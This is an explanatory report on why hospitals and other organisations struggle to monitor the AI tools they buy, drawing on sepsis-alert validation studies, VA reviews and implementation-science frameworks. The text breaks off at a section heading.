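# Why organisations fail to oversee the AI systems they adopt

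## What must an organisation do to oversee an AI system after adopting it?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from a software company. They must oversee the system themselves, which means finding out whether it performs well on their own patients, customers or cases, and changing or removing it when it does not. The seller cannot do this for them. The work begins in earnest at *go-live*, the day staff start using the system for real. Hospitals offer the best-documented examples of how hard oversight is.

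On 4 December 2022, Harris Health, a county hospital system in Houston, Texas, switched on a score for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. The score came from Epic, which makes the hospitals' electronic health record software. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and at 6 or above, the level Epic recommended, an alert interrupted any doctor or nurse who opened the chart. Staff could not tell from the alerts how often they were right. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) checked 145,885 emergency visits from 2023 to work out which patients had developed sepsis, and when. Their results, published in November 2024, almost two years after the launch, showed that the alert gave timely warning of only about one case in seven. Harris Health had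 at least collected data for quality assurance before the launch, and had people who could analyse it. A hospital without such people could run the same alert for two years without finding out how well it worked.

### Who controls what

Epic is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market (also called a vendor or developer in health IT). Harris Health is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Statutes such as the EU's AI Act define both words for their own purposes, but the plain meanings are enough here. The difficulty is that neither party controls everything that makes the alert work or fail. Epic holds the formula and decides when to revise it, while the hospital holds the patient records and its managers decide who sees an alert and what they should do next.

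The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, shows how much Epic and the hospitals depend on each other. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems, all of which had done the tuning. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set its alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have been badly wrong. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis patients became septic before they had one. To score these patients reliably any sooner, the hospital would have to speed up its laboratory or have Epic change the model to work without the test.

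### Reading performance from a table of counts

The Houston figures help explain the terms. In this table, an alert counts as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, the window Epic recommends.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 550 | 6,633 | 7,183 |
| No alert | 3,180 | 135,522 | 138,702 |
| Total | 3,730 | 142,155 | 145,885 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that the tool flags, which was 550 of 3,730, or 14.7%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 550 of 7,183, or a little under 8%. Staff therefore saw about thirteen alerts for each correct one. Overall accuracy is close to useless here because sepsis is rare. The alert classified about 93% of visits correctly, but a tool that never alerted anyone would have been correct for 97%.

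The definition of a correct alert matters just as much. If any sepsis during the hospital stay counts, the same alerts have a sensitivity of 41.5% and a positive predictive value of 31.4%. Provider and deployer can disagree over this definition. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that the first Epic model had missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis at Michigan's hospitals, a much worse performance than Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers acknowledged that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to be useful to clinicians. Those results were published before Harris Health started using the score.

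A table of counts cannot show *calibration*, which is how closely the risks a tool predicts match what then happens. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, gives the standard example that if a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients a 10% risk of death, about 10% of them die. A tool can rank patients in the right order and still predict twice the true risk for every one of them. That does little harm if staff use only the ranking, but a good deal of harm if they use the predicted risk to decide whether to operate.

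All these figures can change once a tool is in use. *Drift* is a change in a tool's performance caused by changes in the patients, the data, clinical practice or the surrounding software. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, measured drift in a score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses to estimate the chance that a veteran will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Sensitivity hardly changed, but among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, which meant some 18,000 more false positives.

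The published counts suggest that positive predictive value fell mainly because a smaller share of veterans went into hospital or died, 3.0% compared with 3.8% at the start of those years. The tool always flags the same share of veterans, so with sensitivity unchanged, that drop alone would bring positive predictive value down to about 14.4%, which is nearly the whole of the fall. A monitoring team that tracked only positive predictive value might have rebuilt a model that was still finding about the same share of cases, and one that tracked only sensitivity would have noticed nothing.

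### One case or many

In *case-level review*, a person checks one output before acting on it, as when a doctor sees an alert, examines the patient and decides against antibiotics. This helps catch false alarms, but it does nothing about the 3,180 cases in the table that the alert missed, because there was no alert to check. Finding those cases takes *system-level oversight*, which means measuring how a tool performs over many cases and being able to change, restrict or withdraw it.

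Organisations are tempted to rely on individual users' care in place of their own oversight. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which some of them use to draft notes and summarise patients' care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that VA leaders likened the tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of the individual user. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Federal policy does tell agencies to cut needless bureaucracy, but it also requires them to manage risk in proportion to the danger, and the inspectors thought the VA had neglected that requirement.

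### The sequence of oversight

System-level oversight requires an organisation to know which tools are running, name an owner for each, measure performance, notice changes, decide how to respond, and then correct or withdraw the tool. Each step depends on the ones before it, so an organisation that misses one has to guess at the rest.

An organisation needs an up-to-date list of the AI tools it is running and some way to measure their use. This takes some work when the software arrives inside a general office package. The VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the chat tools for patient care, so the inspectors relied on indirect evidence, such as a staff-built app for sharing prompts, where 79 of the 135 entries were clinical. Classification also matters. The VA rated a different product, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes, as high-impact, and so had to test and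 monitor it. It did not rate the chat tools as high-impact, although staff were using them for much the same job, so those safeguards never applied.

An owner needs time, some expertise and standing in the organisation. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that split the role between a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional because none of them can judge the whole system alone. At the VA, two offices coordinated AI for health care without a formal governance relationship. The AI lead at the VA's patient safety centre reported meeting with the health system's digital office only once about AI.

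To measure how well an AI tool works, an organisation needs someone to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A hospital may learn the true outcome late or never, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out, and a steady overall figure can hide failure in one ethnic group. Successful treatment can also make a correct alert look like a false alarm. If a doctor acts on the alert and the patient never deteriorates, the record shows an alert with no illness after it, so the tool appears worse when staff respond well. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls this problem confounding medical interventions. The VA had nothing to compare for its chat tools because nobody could tell which records AI had helped to write.

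To notice a change, the deployer has to measure repeatedly (*post-deployment monitoring*) and decide beforehand how much change is too much. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a worked example with quarterly reviews. The example calls for revalidation if the condition's prevalence rises or falls by more than 10%, or if the AUROC falls below 0.72. (The AUROC measures how well a tool ranks patients; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Deployers can seldom count on the provider for such a plan. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models the US regulator had approved came with one.

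Routine checks can reveal when an AI system's performance has declined. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, an algorithm prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients at high risk of dying. *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, from KFF Health News, reports that a check found the algorithm's predictions had become 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, lead author on a study of the decline, said in Scientific American's version of the article that the algorithm had by then failed hundreds of times to prompt the conversation.

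An organisation must give someone the authority to decide what to do when a monitored measure changes. Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), state in advance who must act and what that person should do. Plans this specific seem to be rare. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of the field and found wide agreement that hospitals should monitor AI systems, but little standard practice on what level of decline should trigger action or what the action should be.

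A deployer that finds a fault can usually move a threshold, change who receives the alerts or switch the tool off, but it normally needs the provider to repair the model. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the institution keep its own log of versions and changes even where the provider supplies the updates, since otherwise it may not know which model produced last month's results. Switching a tool off also gets harder over time. Wong and colleagues explain that the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study could not test the old and new models silently side by side because clinical care already depended on them.

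### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes nobody monitors an AI system after it is adopted. The VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and when the inspectors searched it for mentions of AI, they found none. The search could have missed incidents involving AI, because the form had no category for it and staff may file an incident under what happened to the patient without realising that a chat tool played a part.

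Other organisations have the figures, but nobody acts on them. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, warns that monitoring without agreed responses risks becoming "descriptive rather than protective". An organisation in this position needs somebody whose job is to respond to the figures, because more data will not help.

The remaining failure occurs when the deployer knows about a fault but has no power to fix it. A hospital that finds that a score it bought is missing cases can lower the threshold, but catching more cases this way also produces more false alarms, and the formula stays the same. Oversight tools can have the same problem. The VA's patient safety centre knew that its reporting form had no entry for AI and asked for one in 2025. But the VA shares the form with the Defense Department's health agency, and the request went undecided. The centre planned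 to add the category in the form's next update only after the inspectors published a warning in January 2026.

In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still running Epic's original sepsis model, three years after its replacement came out, and it is hard to tell from outside why. Some may never have measured how well it worked. Others may have seen poor results and not acted, or wanted the new version but lacked the staff to tune it. A few might have had good reasons to keep the old model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers have found AUROCs for it ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. The reason matters because a grant for data analysts would help the organisations that never measured, but not one that is waiting on its supplier.

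### Why the evidence comes from hospitals

Overseeing an AI system after adoption depends mostly on staff time, authority, habit and relations with suppliers, and little on mathematics. *Implementation science* studies how such factors lead organisations to take up, adapt, sustain or drop new practices and technologies. The field developed largely in health care, to explain why treatments that worked in trials so often failed to reach ordinary patients. Its general frameworks are older than clinical AI, and researchers have begun to test them on it. *Critical activities for successful implementation and adoption of AI in healthcare*, for instance, reports whether people with experience of AI thought one of these frameworks, the Quality Implementation Framework, suited such projects.

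Hospitals also supply most of the evidence because they often hold the prediction and the outcome in the same record, whereas a bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Hundreds of hospitals run the same product, so researchers can hold the tool roughly constant and compare results between sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* did this for Epic's first sepsis model and found that nearly all the variation in its results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. But published evaluations tend to come from places with researchers on staff, such as Michigan, Stanford and Pennsylvania, so they probably overstate what an ordinary hospital can do.

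## What do implementation science frameworks predict, and how well have they been tested?

Researchers have written many frameworks to explain why organisations fail to use new technology. Trisha Greenhalgh's group at Oxford found 28 that might apply to technology in health and social care. Most are structured lists of things that help or hinder that use, and they overlap heavily. Three frameworks are useful for understanding oversight: NASSS, which covers suppliers and abandoned technologies; the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR), which has come closest to being properly tested; and Normalization Process Theory, which treats monitoring as work that somebody has to do.

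Implementation science frameworks were developed to study whether staff take up a new practice and keep using it, not to explain oversight. By that standard, a sepsis alert that stays in use on every ward for two years is a success, whether or not it detects any sepsis.

### NASSS

NASSS stands for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Adoption*, based the framework partly on earlier research and partly on six British technology programmes, which they followed for up to three years across more than 20 organisations. They spent over 400 hours watching people work and carried out 165 interviews.

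Most of the programmes struggled. Fewer than five families actively used one web portal for organising a relative's care. Seven people with cognitive impairment agreed to carry GPS trackers, and three were still using them when the 18-month study ended. A prenatal diabetes clinic gave up video consultations, although two other services at the same hospital trust came to hold about a fifth of their follow-up appointments by video. Pendant alarms, which people wear to call for help, were the only devices for patients in wide use.

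One programme included a predictive model that flagged people at high risk of going into hospital so that staff could plan their care. Although it was officially business as usual, staff chose people using both the risk score and their own judgement, and sometimes shared care plans outside the system. Anyone evaluating the model would first have had to find out who was using it and for what.

The questions in NASSS fall into seven domains: the illness or condition, the technology, its value to developers and patients, the people meant to use it, the organisation, the wider legal and professional context, and how all of these adapt to one another over time. Users of the framework rate each answer as simple (predictable, with few parts), complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (dynamic, unpredictable and hard to break down). The case studies suggested that complicated programmes were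 difficult but possible to implement, while those that were complex in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed".

Five questions about the organisation cover its general capacity to innovate, its readiness for this particular technology, how hard it will be to agree on adoption and funding, how far teams will have to change their routines, and what work implementation involves and who will do it. On capacity to innovate, the simple case is a well-led organisation with *slack*, meaning spare resources that managers can put into new projects. The complex case is an organisation with frozen posts, weak leadership and a habit of punishing people who take risks. The work of implementation includes monitoring the technology's impact. In all six programmes, Greenhalgh and colleagues found that implementation took a lot of work, much of it hidden, and they note that planners typically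 underestimate it.

The domain on adaptation over time comes closest to oversight. One of its questions is about how much room there is to keep adapting the technology and the service around it, and another is about how well the organisation handles critical events. Greenhalgh and colleagues tie the second to an organisation's ability to detect trouble and coordinate a response. They also warn, citing earlier research, that new health IT can weaken this ability by leaving staff less time to talk and by hiding important trends in too much data. They also cite the Dynamic Sustainability Framework of Chambers and colleagues, which holds that an innovation must keep adapting to its local setting to last. If that is right, a hospital can never stop paying attention to a technology it has adopted.

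### CFIR

Damschroder, Aron and colleagues (2009), in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice*, merged 19 existing theories into a single list of *constructs*, defined factors that may affect whether an organisation gets a new practice into use. After surveying researchers who had used the list, Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, published a longer version with 48 constructs and 19 subconstructs. Its five domains are the innovation itself, the outer setting (such as laws, funders and competitors), the inner setting (the organisation), the individuals involved, and the process of implementation.

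Two entries in the inner setting are relevant to who can monitor AI. *Available resources* originally meant the money, training, space and time an organisation dedicates to implementation and ongoing operations. The 2022 version narrows this to funding, space and equipment, and covers staffing levels under a separate heading. *Information technology infrastructure*, which the revision added, covers systems for storing, managing, reporting and analysing data. The definition concerns systems rather than people, so a hospital could do well on it without having anyone who can calculate a positive predictive value.

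*Reflecting and evaluating* belongs to the process domain. In 2009 it meant feedback and regular debriefing about how implementation was going. The 2022 version separates evaluating the implementation from evaluating the innovation. A hospital that adopts a sepsis alert evaluates its implementation when it checks how many nurses have done the training and respond to the alert. To evaluate the innovation, it would have to find out whether the alert identifies patients with sepsis.

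CFIR's guidance, however, defines implementation as a set of activities that end once the innovation is in place, while the innovation itself continues. Evaluation is part of implementation, so on a strict reading it ends too. That may be reasonable for a treatment whose effects are well established, but a predictive model can drift long after everyone has learned to use it.

The framework's outcomes leave a similar gap. *Conceptualizing outcomes for use with the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR)* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) lists adoption, implementation and sustainment, which are roughly whether decision-makers choose the innovation, whether people use it, and whether they keep using it. It treats the innovation's effects on patients and staff as a different kind of outcome, with causes outside CFIR. A hospital that used an alert for ten years would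 therefore do very well on sustainment even if the alert was useless.

### Normalization Process Theory

May and Finch (2009), in *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices*, set out a theory that divides the work of making a new practice routine into four kinds. *Coherence* is making sense of the practice and the reasons for it, *cognitive participation* is getting people to commit to it, *collective action* is carrying it out, and *reflexive monitoring* is appraising and reshaping it. *What helped and hindered implementation of an intervention package*, a study of efforts to reduce smoking in pregnancy, defines reflexive monitoring as keeping an innovation under review and "adapting it intelligently to changing circumstances". The original model dealt only with collective action. According to *Understanding implementation context and social processes*, the theory's developers added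 the other three kinds later.

Reflexive monitoring itself has four parts, which *Pain Management Program in Cardiology* sets out in applying the theory to a hospital programme. They are easiest to see with a sepsis alert:

- *Systematization* is collecting information about effects, such as how many alerts were correct and how many cases the tool missed.
- *Communal appraisal* is judging that information together, as when a committee decides whether one correct alert in thirteen is good enough.
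- *Individual appraisal* is each person's judgement of what the practice does to their own work. A nurse who has dismissed a dozen false alarms this week will have one.
- *Reconfiguration* is changing the practice in response, for instance by moving the threshold.

Individual appraisal happens without anyone organising it, because people form opinions about anything that interrupts them. But they base those opinions on the alerts they see, so a hospital that skips systematization will tend to hear about false alarms and not about missed cases. The obvious response is to raise the alert threshold, which makes the tool miss more cases.

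### Six predictions about oversight

The frameworks cover how organisations take up and sustain new practices, so they can be applied to oversight by treating it as the new practice. A hospital that decides to measure how well its sepsis alert performs every quarter, for example, is asking several departments to take on unfamiliar work, find time for it and keep it up. Applying the frameworks this way is still an inference, and so are most of the predictions that follow. Greenhalgh and colleagues do not believe anyone can firmly predict which parts of NASSS will be critical, and the original CFIR paper lists constructs without specifying how they interact. The predictions therefore describe, at best, tendencies across many organisations.

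1. Organisations with spare staff time, and with people who can analyse data, will monitor more. Greenhalgh and colleagues do state that slack helps organisations to innovate. That it also helps them to monitor is an inference, and the emphasis on analysts goes a step further.

2. Organisations that make a named person responsible for evaluating a tool after go-live, and give that person time to do it, will notice problems sooner. NASSS has its question about who will do the work, and CFIR has a role for people who lead implementation. Both are mainly about getting a technology into use, so the extension to later years is an inference.

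3. The more an organisation depends on its supplier, the less it will be able to correct. NASSS rates a technology as more complex if the organisation would be stuck without its supplier, and Greenhalgh and colleagues describe companies that lock their customers in. Their main worry is a supplier that leaves the market. One that stays in business but is slow to repair its model is a somewhat different problem.

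4. Tools that are complex in several domains at once will get worse oversight. The version of this about uptake is the nearest thing NASSS has to a law. The version about oversight will be harder to confirm, because if organisations drop most of their complex tools, a survey of AI in use will find mainly the simpler ones.

5. Monitoring will last only where the people who do it can get something changed. Normalization Process Theory makes reconfiguration part of monitoring, and the 2022 CFIR added *adapting* to its list of processes. It is an inference that people stop measuring when their measurements lead nowhere, though not a very daring one.

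6. Oversight will fade when the project money runs out. Several organisations in the NASSS case studies did not appear to recognise that they needed a budget for implementation and maintenance on top of the price of the technology. Greenhalgh and colleagues also report an observation by Van Dyk that a service which outgrows its pilot usually has to move from a research grant to a regular budget. The inference is that monitoring is an easy thing to leave behind in the move.

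### Two hospitals

To see how the predictions would apply, suppose a rural hospital with 25 beds switches on a sepsis score that came with its record software, while a large teaching hospital builds its own model.

| | Rural hospital, bought score | Teaching hospital, own model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | Already installed, little to customise | Built to order and connected to live records |
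| People who could measure performance | A quality nurse with several other jobs | Data scientists and clinical researchers |
| Sepsis cases a year | 40 | 2,000 |
| What the hospital can change | Threshold, recipients, on or off | All of these, and the model itself |
| Likeliest way for oversight to fail | Nobody looks | The builders leave or their grant ends |

On the NASSS ratings for getting a technology into use, the rural hospital has an easier task in several respects than an organisation adopting a large bespoke system, which counts as complex. The hospital has little to install or customise and no new infrastructure to pay for. NASSS would therefore predict a fair chance of wide use for the hospital's score, at least on technical grounds. The predictions for oversight are less favourable, because the hospital may never have needed a project team to get the score running and would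 then have no team to take charge of it afterwards. Ease of adoption could make oversight worse, and a framework that measures only uptake would not detect this.

The rural hospital also sees too few sepsis cases to measure reliably what share of them the score catches, a problem that none of the frameworks covers. Suppose the true share is 60%. With 40 cases a year, the hospital could easily measure a sensitivity anywhere from 45% to 75% by chance alone. If the true figure fell to 50%, the hospital would need around 190 cases, or nearly five years' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard. The teaching hospital sees that many cases in about five weeks. An analyst could help the rural hospital notice that the score had stopped running or that alerts had doubled. But however well it was staffed, the hospital could track sensitivity only by pooling its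 data with other hospitals or relying on somebody who already does.

This suggests amending the prediction about resources, since a small hospital's oversight may depend on whether it belongs to a larger system that can lend it analysts and comparable data. CFIR has a construct for an organisation's ties to outside bodies, but Damschroder and colleagues included it in 2009 because well-connected organisations tend to adopt new practices faster.

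*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, 2026) describes 18 months at a large teaching hospital in Hebei, China, whose AI tools included a system based on a large language model that took patients' histories before they saw a doctor. Although the hospital ran its own AI platform and had a dedicated AI laboratory with a formal mandate, it had to suspend one of its clinical uses of AI until it had settled who had the authority to make updates.

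The Hebei hospital's published figures include more than 24,000 patient interactions and about 110 uses a day. They show that a well-equipped hospital can get an AI tool into steady use, as the frameworks would predict. Tian notes that the figures do not measure clinical effectiveness.

### The evidence from a weight-loss programme

The most informative test of CFIR looked at a weight-management programme called MOVE!, which the VA sent to all its medical centres in the mid-2000s. By the second year some centres had no participants, while the most successful had 37 for every 1,000 eligible veterans. Damschroder and Lowery (2013), in *Evaluation of a large-scale weight management program*, used CFIR to find out why. They interviewed 24 staff at five centres by telephone. Their team then rated each construct at each centre from −2 (a strong hindrance) to +2 (a strong help), and compared two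 centres where the programme had gone well with two where it had gone badly. The fifth had failed at first and was trying again.

Ten of the 31 constructs separated the successful centres strongly from the unsuccessful ones, and two more did so weakly. (The paper's abstract gives "executing" as one of the ten. The ratings show that it was planning, and that no centre had a formal plan to execute.) Six of the ten belonged to the inner setting. Several of the ratings bear on the predictions about oversight:

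| Construct | Unsuccessful centres | Successful centres | Separated them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting and evaluating | −1, −2 | +1, +2 | Strongly |
| Goals and feedback | −2, −1 | +1, +2 | Strongly |
| Leadership engagement | −2, −1 | +2, +2 | Strongly |
| Available resources | −2, −2 | +1, −1 | Weakly |
| External policy and incentives | −1, −2 | 0, +1 | Weakly |
| Formally appointed leader | −1, +2 | +2, +2 | No |

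Evaluation was a good predictor of success. At one successful centre, a nurse brought a printout of patients' visits and weights to a team meeting every other week, which took 20 or 30 minutes of the staff's lunch break. At the other, the coordinator sent the physician in charge a summary every quarter. At one of the unsuccessful centres, a coordinator was trying to compile similar data on paper in the time she could spare from patients.

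Resources mattered less than one might expect, since every centre was short of staff time and space. Evaluation may also have brought in some of the resources. One regional coordinator used data from the programme to win money for dedicated staff at every medical centre in the region. If that is common, the prediction that spare resources lead to monitoring is at least partly backwards, and a hospital that starts with a crude count of its alerts may be better placed to ask for an analyst than one that waits for an analyst before it starts.

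The result for appointed leaders fits poorly with the prediction about a named owner. One unsuccessful centre had a coordinator with the highest possible rating and an active physician champion. The coordinator even bought supplies for the programme with her own money. The programme still reached only 3.4 of every 1,000 eligible veterans, because heads of department would not release staff who had volunteered to help. A named owner may be necessary, but this coordinator lacked both the time and the support the job required.

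With only four centres to compare, luck could explain some of this. If the ratings had no connection with success, and no two centres tied, both successful centres would outscore both unsuccessful ones on one construct in six. About 28 constructs had enough information to compare, so luck alone would produce this pattern on about five of them on average. Damschroder and Lowery found it on twelve. That is encouraging, but the ratings for any one centre tend to rise and fall together. People at a failing programme may well describe everything about it negatively, and the interviews took place after everyone knew the outcomes. Damschroder and Lowery recommend that analysts rate sites without knowing which succeeded, and they raise the point as a limitation of their own study.

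The measure of success is another reason for caution. One of the unsuccessful centres had been in the top quarter of the country for participation in the programme's first year, but its staff gave veterans an initial assessment, referred them to a community programme and did not follow them up. Its participation figures alone would have made it look like an example to the others. Figures for how many hospitals "use" or "govern" AI could be misleading in the same way.

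### Other tests, and the lack of them

Researchers have mostly applied the frameworks after implementation. Damschroder and colleagues' 2022 revision of CFIR cites a review of 26 studies that made substantial use of the framework, 15 of which applied it after implementation. Explaining a failure is much easier than predicting one, and CFIR has 67 constructs and subconstructs, so a researcher will nearly always find something that fits.

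NASSS has been used a little more to anticipate problems. Before publication, Greenhalgh and colleagues shared a near-final version with people working on ten other programmes, who found it helpful. Some used it to anticipate problems and others to explain past ones. The researchers compare this exercise to a check of *face validity*, meaning whether something looks sensible to people who know the subject. A stronger test would be to rate a set of programmes at the start, seal the ratings, and check a few years later how many had gone as expected.

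Normalization Process Theory is in a similar position. *Development of a theory of implementation and integration* (2009) concluded that the theory was robust enough to merit formal testing. *'It's like trying to ice a cake that's not been baked'*, a later study of support for family carers, reported that few studies had tested the theory as a guide to implementation, citing *A qualitative systematic review of studies using the normalization process theory* (McEvoy, Ballini and colleagues, 2014).

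A measure of *organisational readiness* ought to be the most useful thing in the field, because it would let people assess a hospital before it buys anything. Bryan Weiner's theory defines readiness as a shared state of mind in which an organisation's members are committed to a change and believe that together they can make it. CFIR originally had its own version, made up of engaged leaders, available resources and access to information, but the 2022 revision removed it. Damschroder and colleagues explain that people broadly agree that readiness depends on many factors, but don't agree which ones. They now class it as a possible predictor of outcomes, to be assessed beforehand.

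Readiness is also specific to a particular change, so a hospital whose staff are eager to start using an AI tool may have no interest in auditing it. If a survey of "AI readiness" does not distinguish readiness to use AI from readiness to audit it, the hospitals most likely to adopt tools without checking them could score highest.

Applications of these frameworks to AI have so far provided weaker tests than the MOVE! study. *Critical activities for successful implementation and adoption of AI in healthcare* reports opinions on whether a framework suits AI projects, which do not show that the framework predicts anything. In *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026) recommend that health systems plan their AI tools with a framework called PRISM and keep evaluating the tools afterwards. This is sensible advice from doctors, and they present it as advice. In *Implementing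 and Embedding Health*, Bracher and May complain that implementation gets too little study in health informatics generally, and that managers often make strategic decisions without the relevant evidence.

Research on AI raises an objection to using the frameworks for prediction. Tian argues that hospitals develop part of their capacity to govern AI only after they deploy it, as practical problems force them to decide who is responsible for what. If so, an assessment before deployment would rule out some hospitals that would have learned on the job. The evidence is 17 sets of documents from a single well-equipped hospital, and members of the research team had helped to produce those documents. It therefore gives little indication of whether a hospital with no data staff would learn the same lessons.

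The other objection is that there may be no implementation to study. Maw and colleagues discuss a survey in which two-thirds of hospital doctors said they used AI in clinical work, largely without their health system's involvement. CFIR and NASSS both cover the decision to adopt, the budget and the people in charge. When doctors open a chatbot on their phones, the organisation has made no decision and put nobody in charge. The frameworks can explain why such a tool spreads, but the prediction about a named owner barely applies.

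### Two rival explanations

Organisations may fail to oversee AI because they lack a reason to, but all six predictions are based on the assumption that they lack the means. A hospital with a dozen good analysts will assign them to whatever its funders and regulators measure. If nobody rewards the hospital for checking a sepsis alert, or penalises it for failing to, checking the alert will probably remain a low priority.

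The MOVE! study offers some support for this. The VA held its managers to targets for blood pressure and cholesterol but had none for the MOVE! programme. At one unsuccessful centre, the coordinator said that the cholesterol target was "what drove the boat", and that classes for other conditions competed with hers for space. The centre's physician champion wanted the VA to rank centres on the programme, arguing that anything measured would probably get attention and improve. But the successful centres had no target for MOVE! either. At one of them, the coordinator asked for a nurse to record patients' blood pressure and cholesterol, so she could show that weight loss helped with the targets her managers cared about. Weak incentives may explain why the programme struggled in general, but they do not explain why some centres did so much better than others.

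The incentive and capacity explanations predict different outcomes. If incentives are the problem, monitoring should rise soon after an outsider starts checking for it, even in hospitals that hire nobody new. Rich hospitals should also neglect tools whose failures have no consequences for them. If capacity is the problem, a new duty to monitor should change little in hospitals without analysts, even if the penalty is severe.

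The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a more cynical explanation in their 1977 essay *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect to see them. The structures earn legitimacy, and organisations keep them somewhat separate from the real work so that neither interferes with the other. Applied to AI, this would mean that hospitals set up AI committees because accreditors and other hospitals think a responsible hospital should have one. CFIR, which Damschroder and colleagues published in 2009, also includes pressure to imitate peers, but as something that drives organisations to implement a practice. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that an organisation can satisfy that pressure without really implementing anything.

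This too has some support in the MOVE! study. The VA required every centre to name a physician champion, but in three of the five centres the champions were largely absent. The centre on its second attempt had spent most of its first year with posters on the walls but no programme, while doctors referred patients to it. Staff may have put up the posters in good faith and then failed to find a room or a dietitian.

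A survey of whether hospitals have an AI committee, policy or inventory cannot distinguish real oversight from ceremonial oversight, because a hospital with either would answer yes. Asking what the committee has changed would reveal more. A hospital that has moved a threshold, or restricted or withdrawn a tool, after looking at its own data has done something that takes effort and brings little recognition. But a hospital with good tools and careful staff might have had nothing to correct, so researchers would do better to ask for the last performance figures the committee saw and what it decided about them.

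The explanations can also be true at the same time. For example, a hospital may lack analysts because nobody pays it to employ them, and then appoint a committee because that is the part of oversight it can afford.

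## What do abandoned health IT programmes show about the ability to correct?

When an organisation stops using a technology, it shows that stopping was possible. Abandonment is therefore useful but ambiguous evidence about who can correct a system. A hospital may drop a tool because staff found a fault and managers acted on it, which is how oversight should work. It may also drop a tool because the money ran out or users gradually stopped using it, which can happen without anyone checking the tool.

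Four well-known health IT projects took between three months and about five years to stop after problems became apparent. Only one involved AI, and the other three were systems for records and orders. The people who noticed a fault in those three systems often could not fix it, and hospitals now face the same difficulty with the algorithms they buy.

### Three months in Los Angeles

In October 2002 Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, the largest private hospital in the western United States, began using Patient Care Expert, software that let doctors order drugs and tests without paper and warned them of dangerous drug interactions. A state law required hospitals to have formal plans for reducing medication errors by 2005. Most hospitals bought such software, but Cedars-Sinai built its own, according to a news report copied in DocNotes' *Cedars Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003). Mark Urman,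 a cardiologist there, said the software raised "too many safety issues in the care of our patients", and other doctors complained that it took too much work. Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003) reported that the hospital had suspended it by late January 2003.

Cedars-Sinai had chosen the system, its doctors met the problems whenever they placed an order, and its managers could switch the software off without asking a supplier. After they did, the hospital investigated and found problems with both clinical and administrative workflows, according to eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004). It carried on with other parts of the system, but doctors faced about three more years without electronic ordering, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*.

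The hospital may have been wrong to stop. Complaints don't measure harm, and software can irritate doctors while still preventing drug errors. John Harold, a former chief of staff, said in NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper* that he had liked using the system but was frustrated by the time it took. Doctors there were happy with computers that gave them test results and X-rays, but objected to one that made them enter information. To find out whether the software was dangerous or merely tiresome, the hospital would have needed to compare medication errors before and after it was introduced.

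The speed of the decision may also have depended on the kind of fault. Slow software annoys influential people several times a day. When Harris Health's sepsis alert missed patients, it didn't take up any of their doctors' time at that moment, so the misses could hardly have provoked a revolt.

### The National Programme for IT

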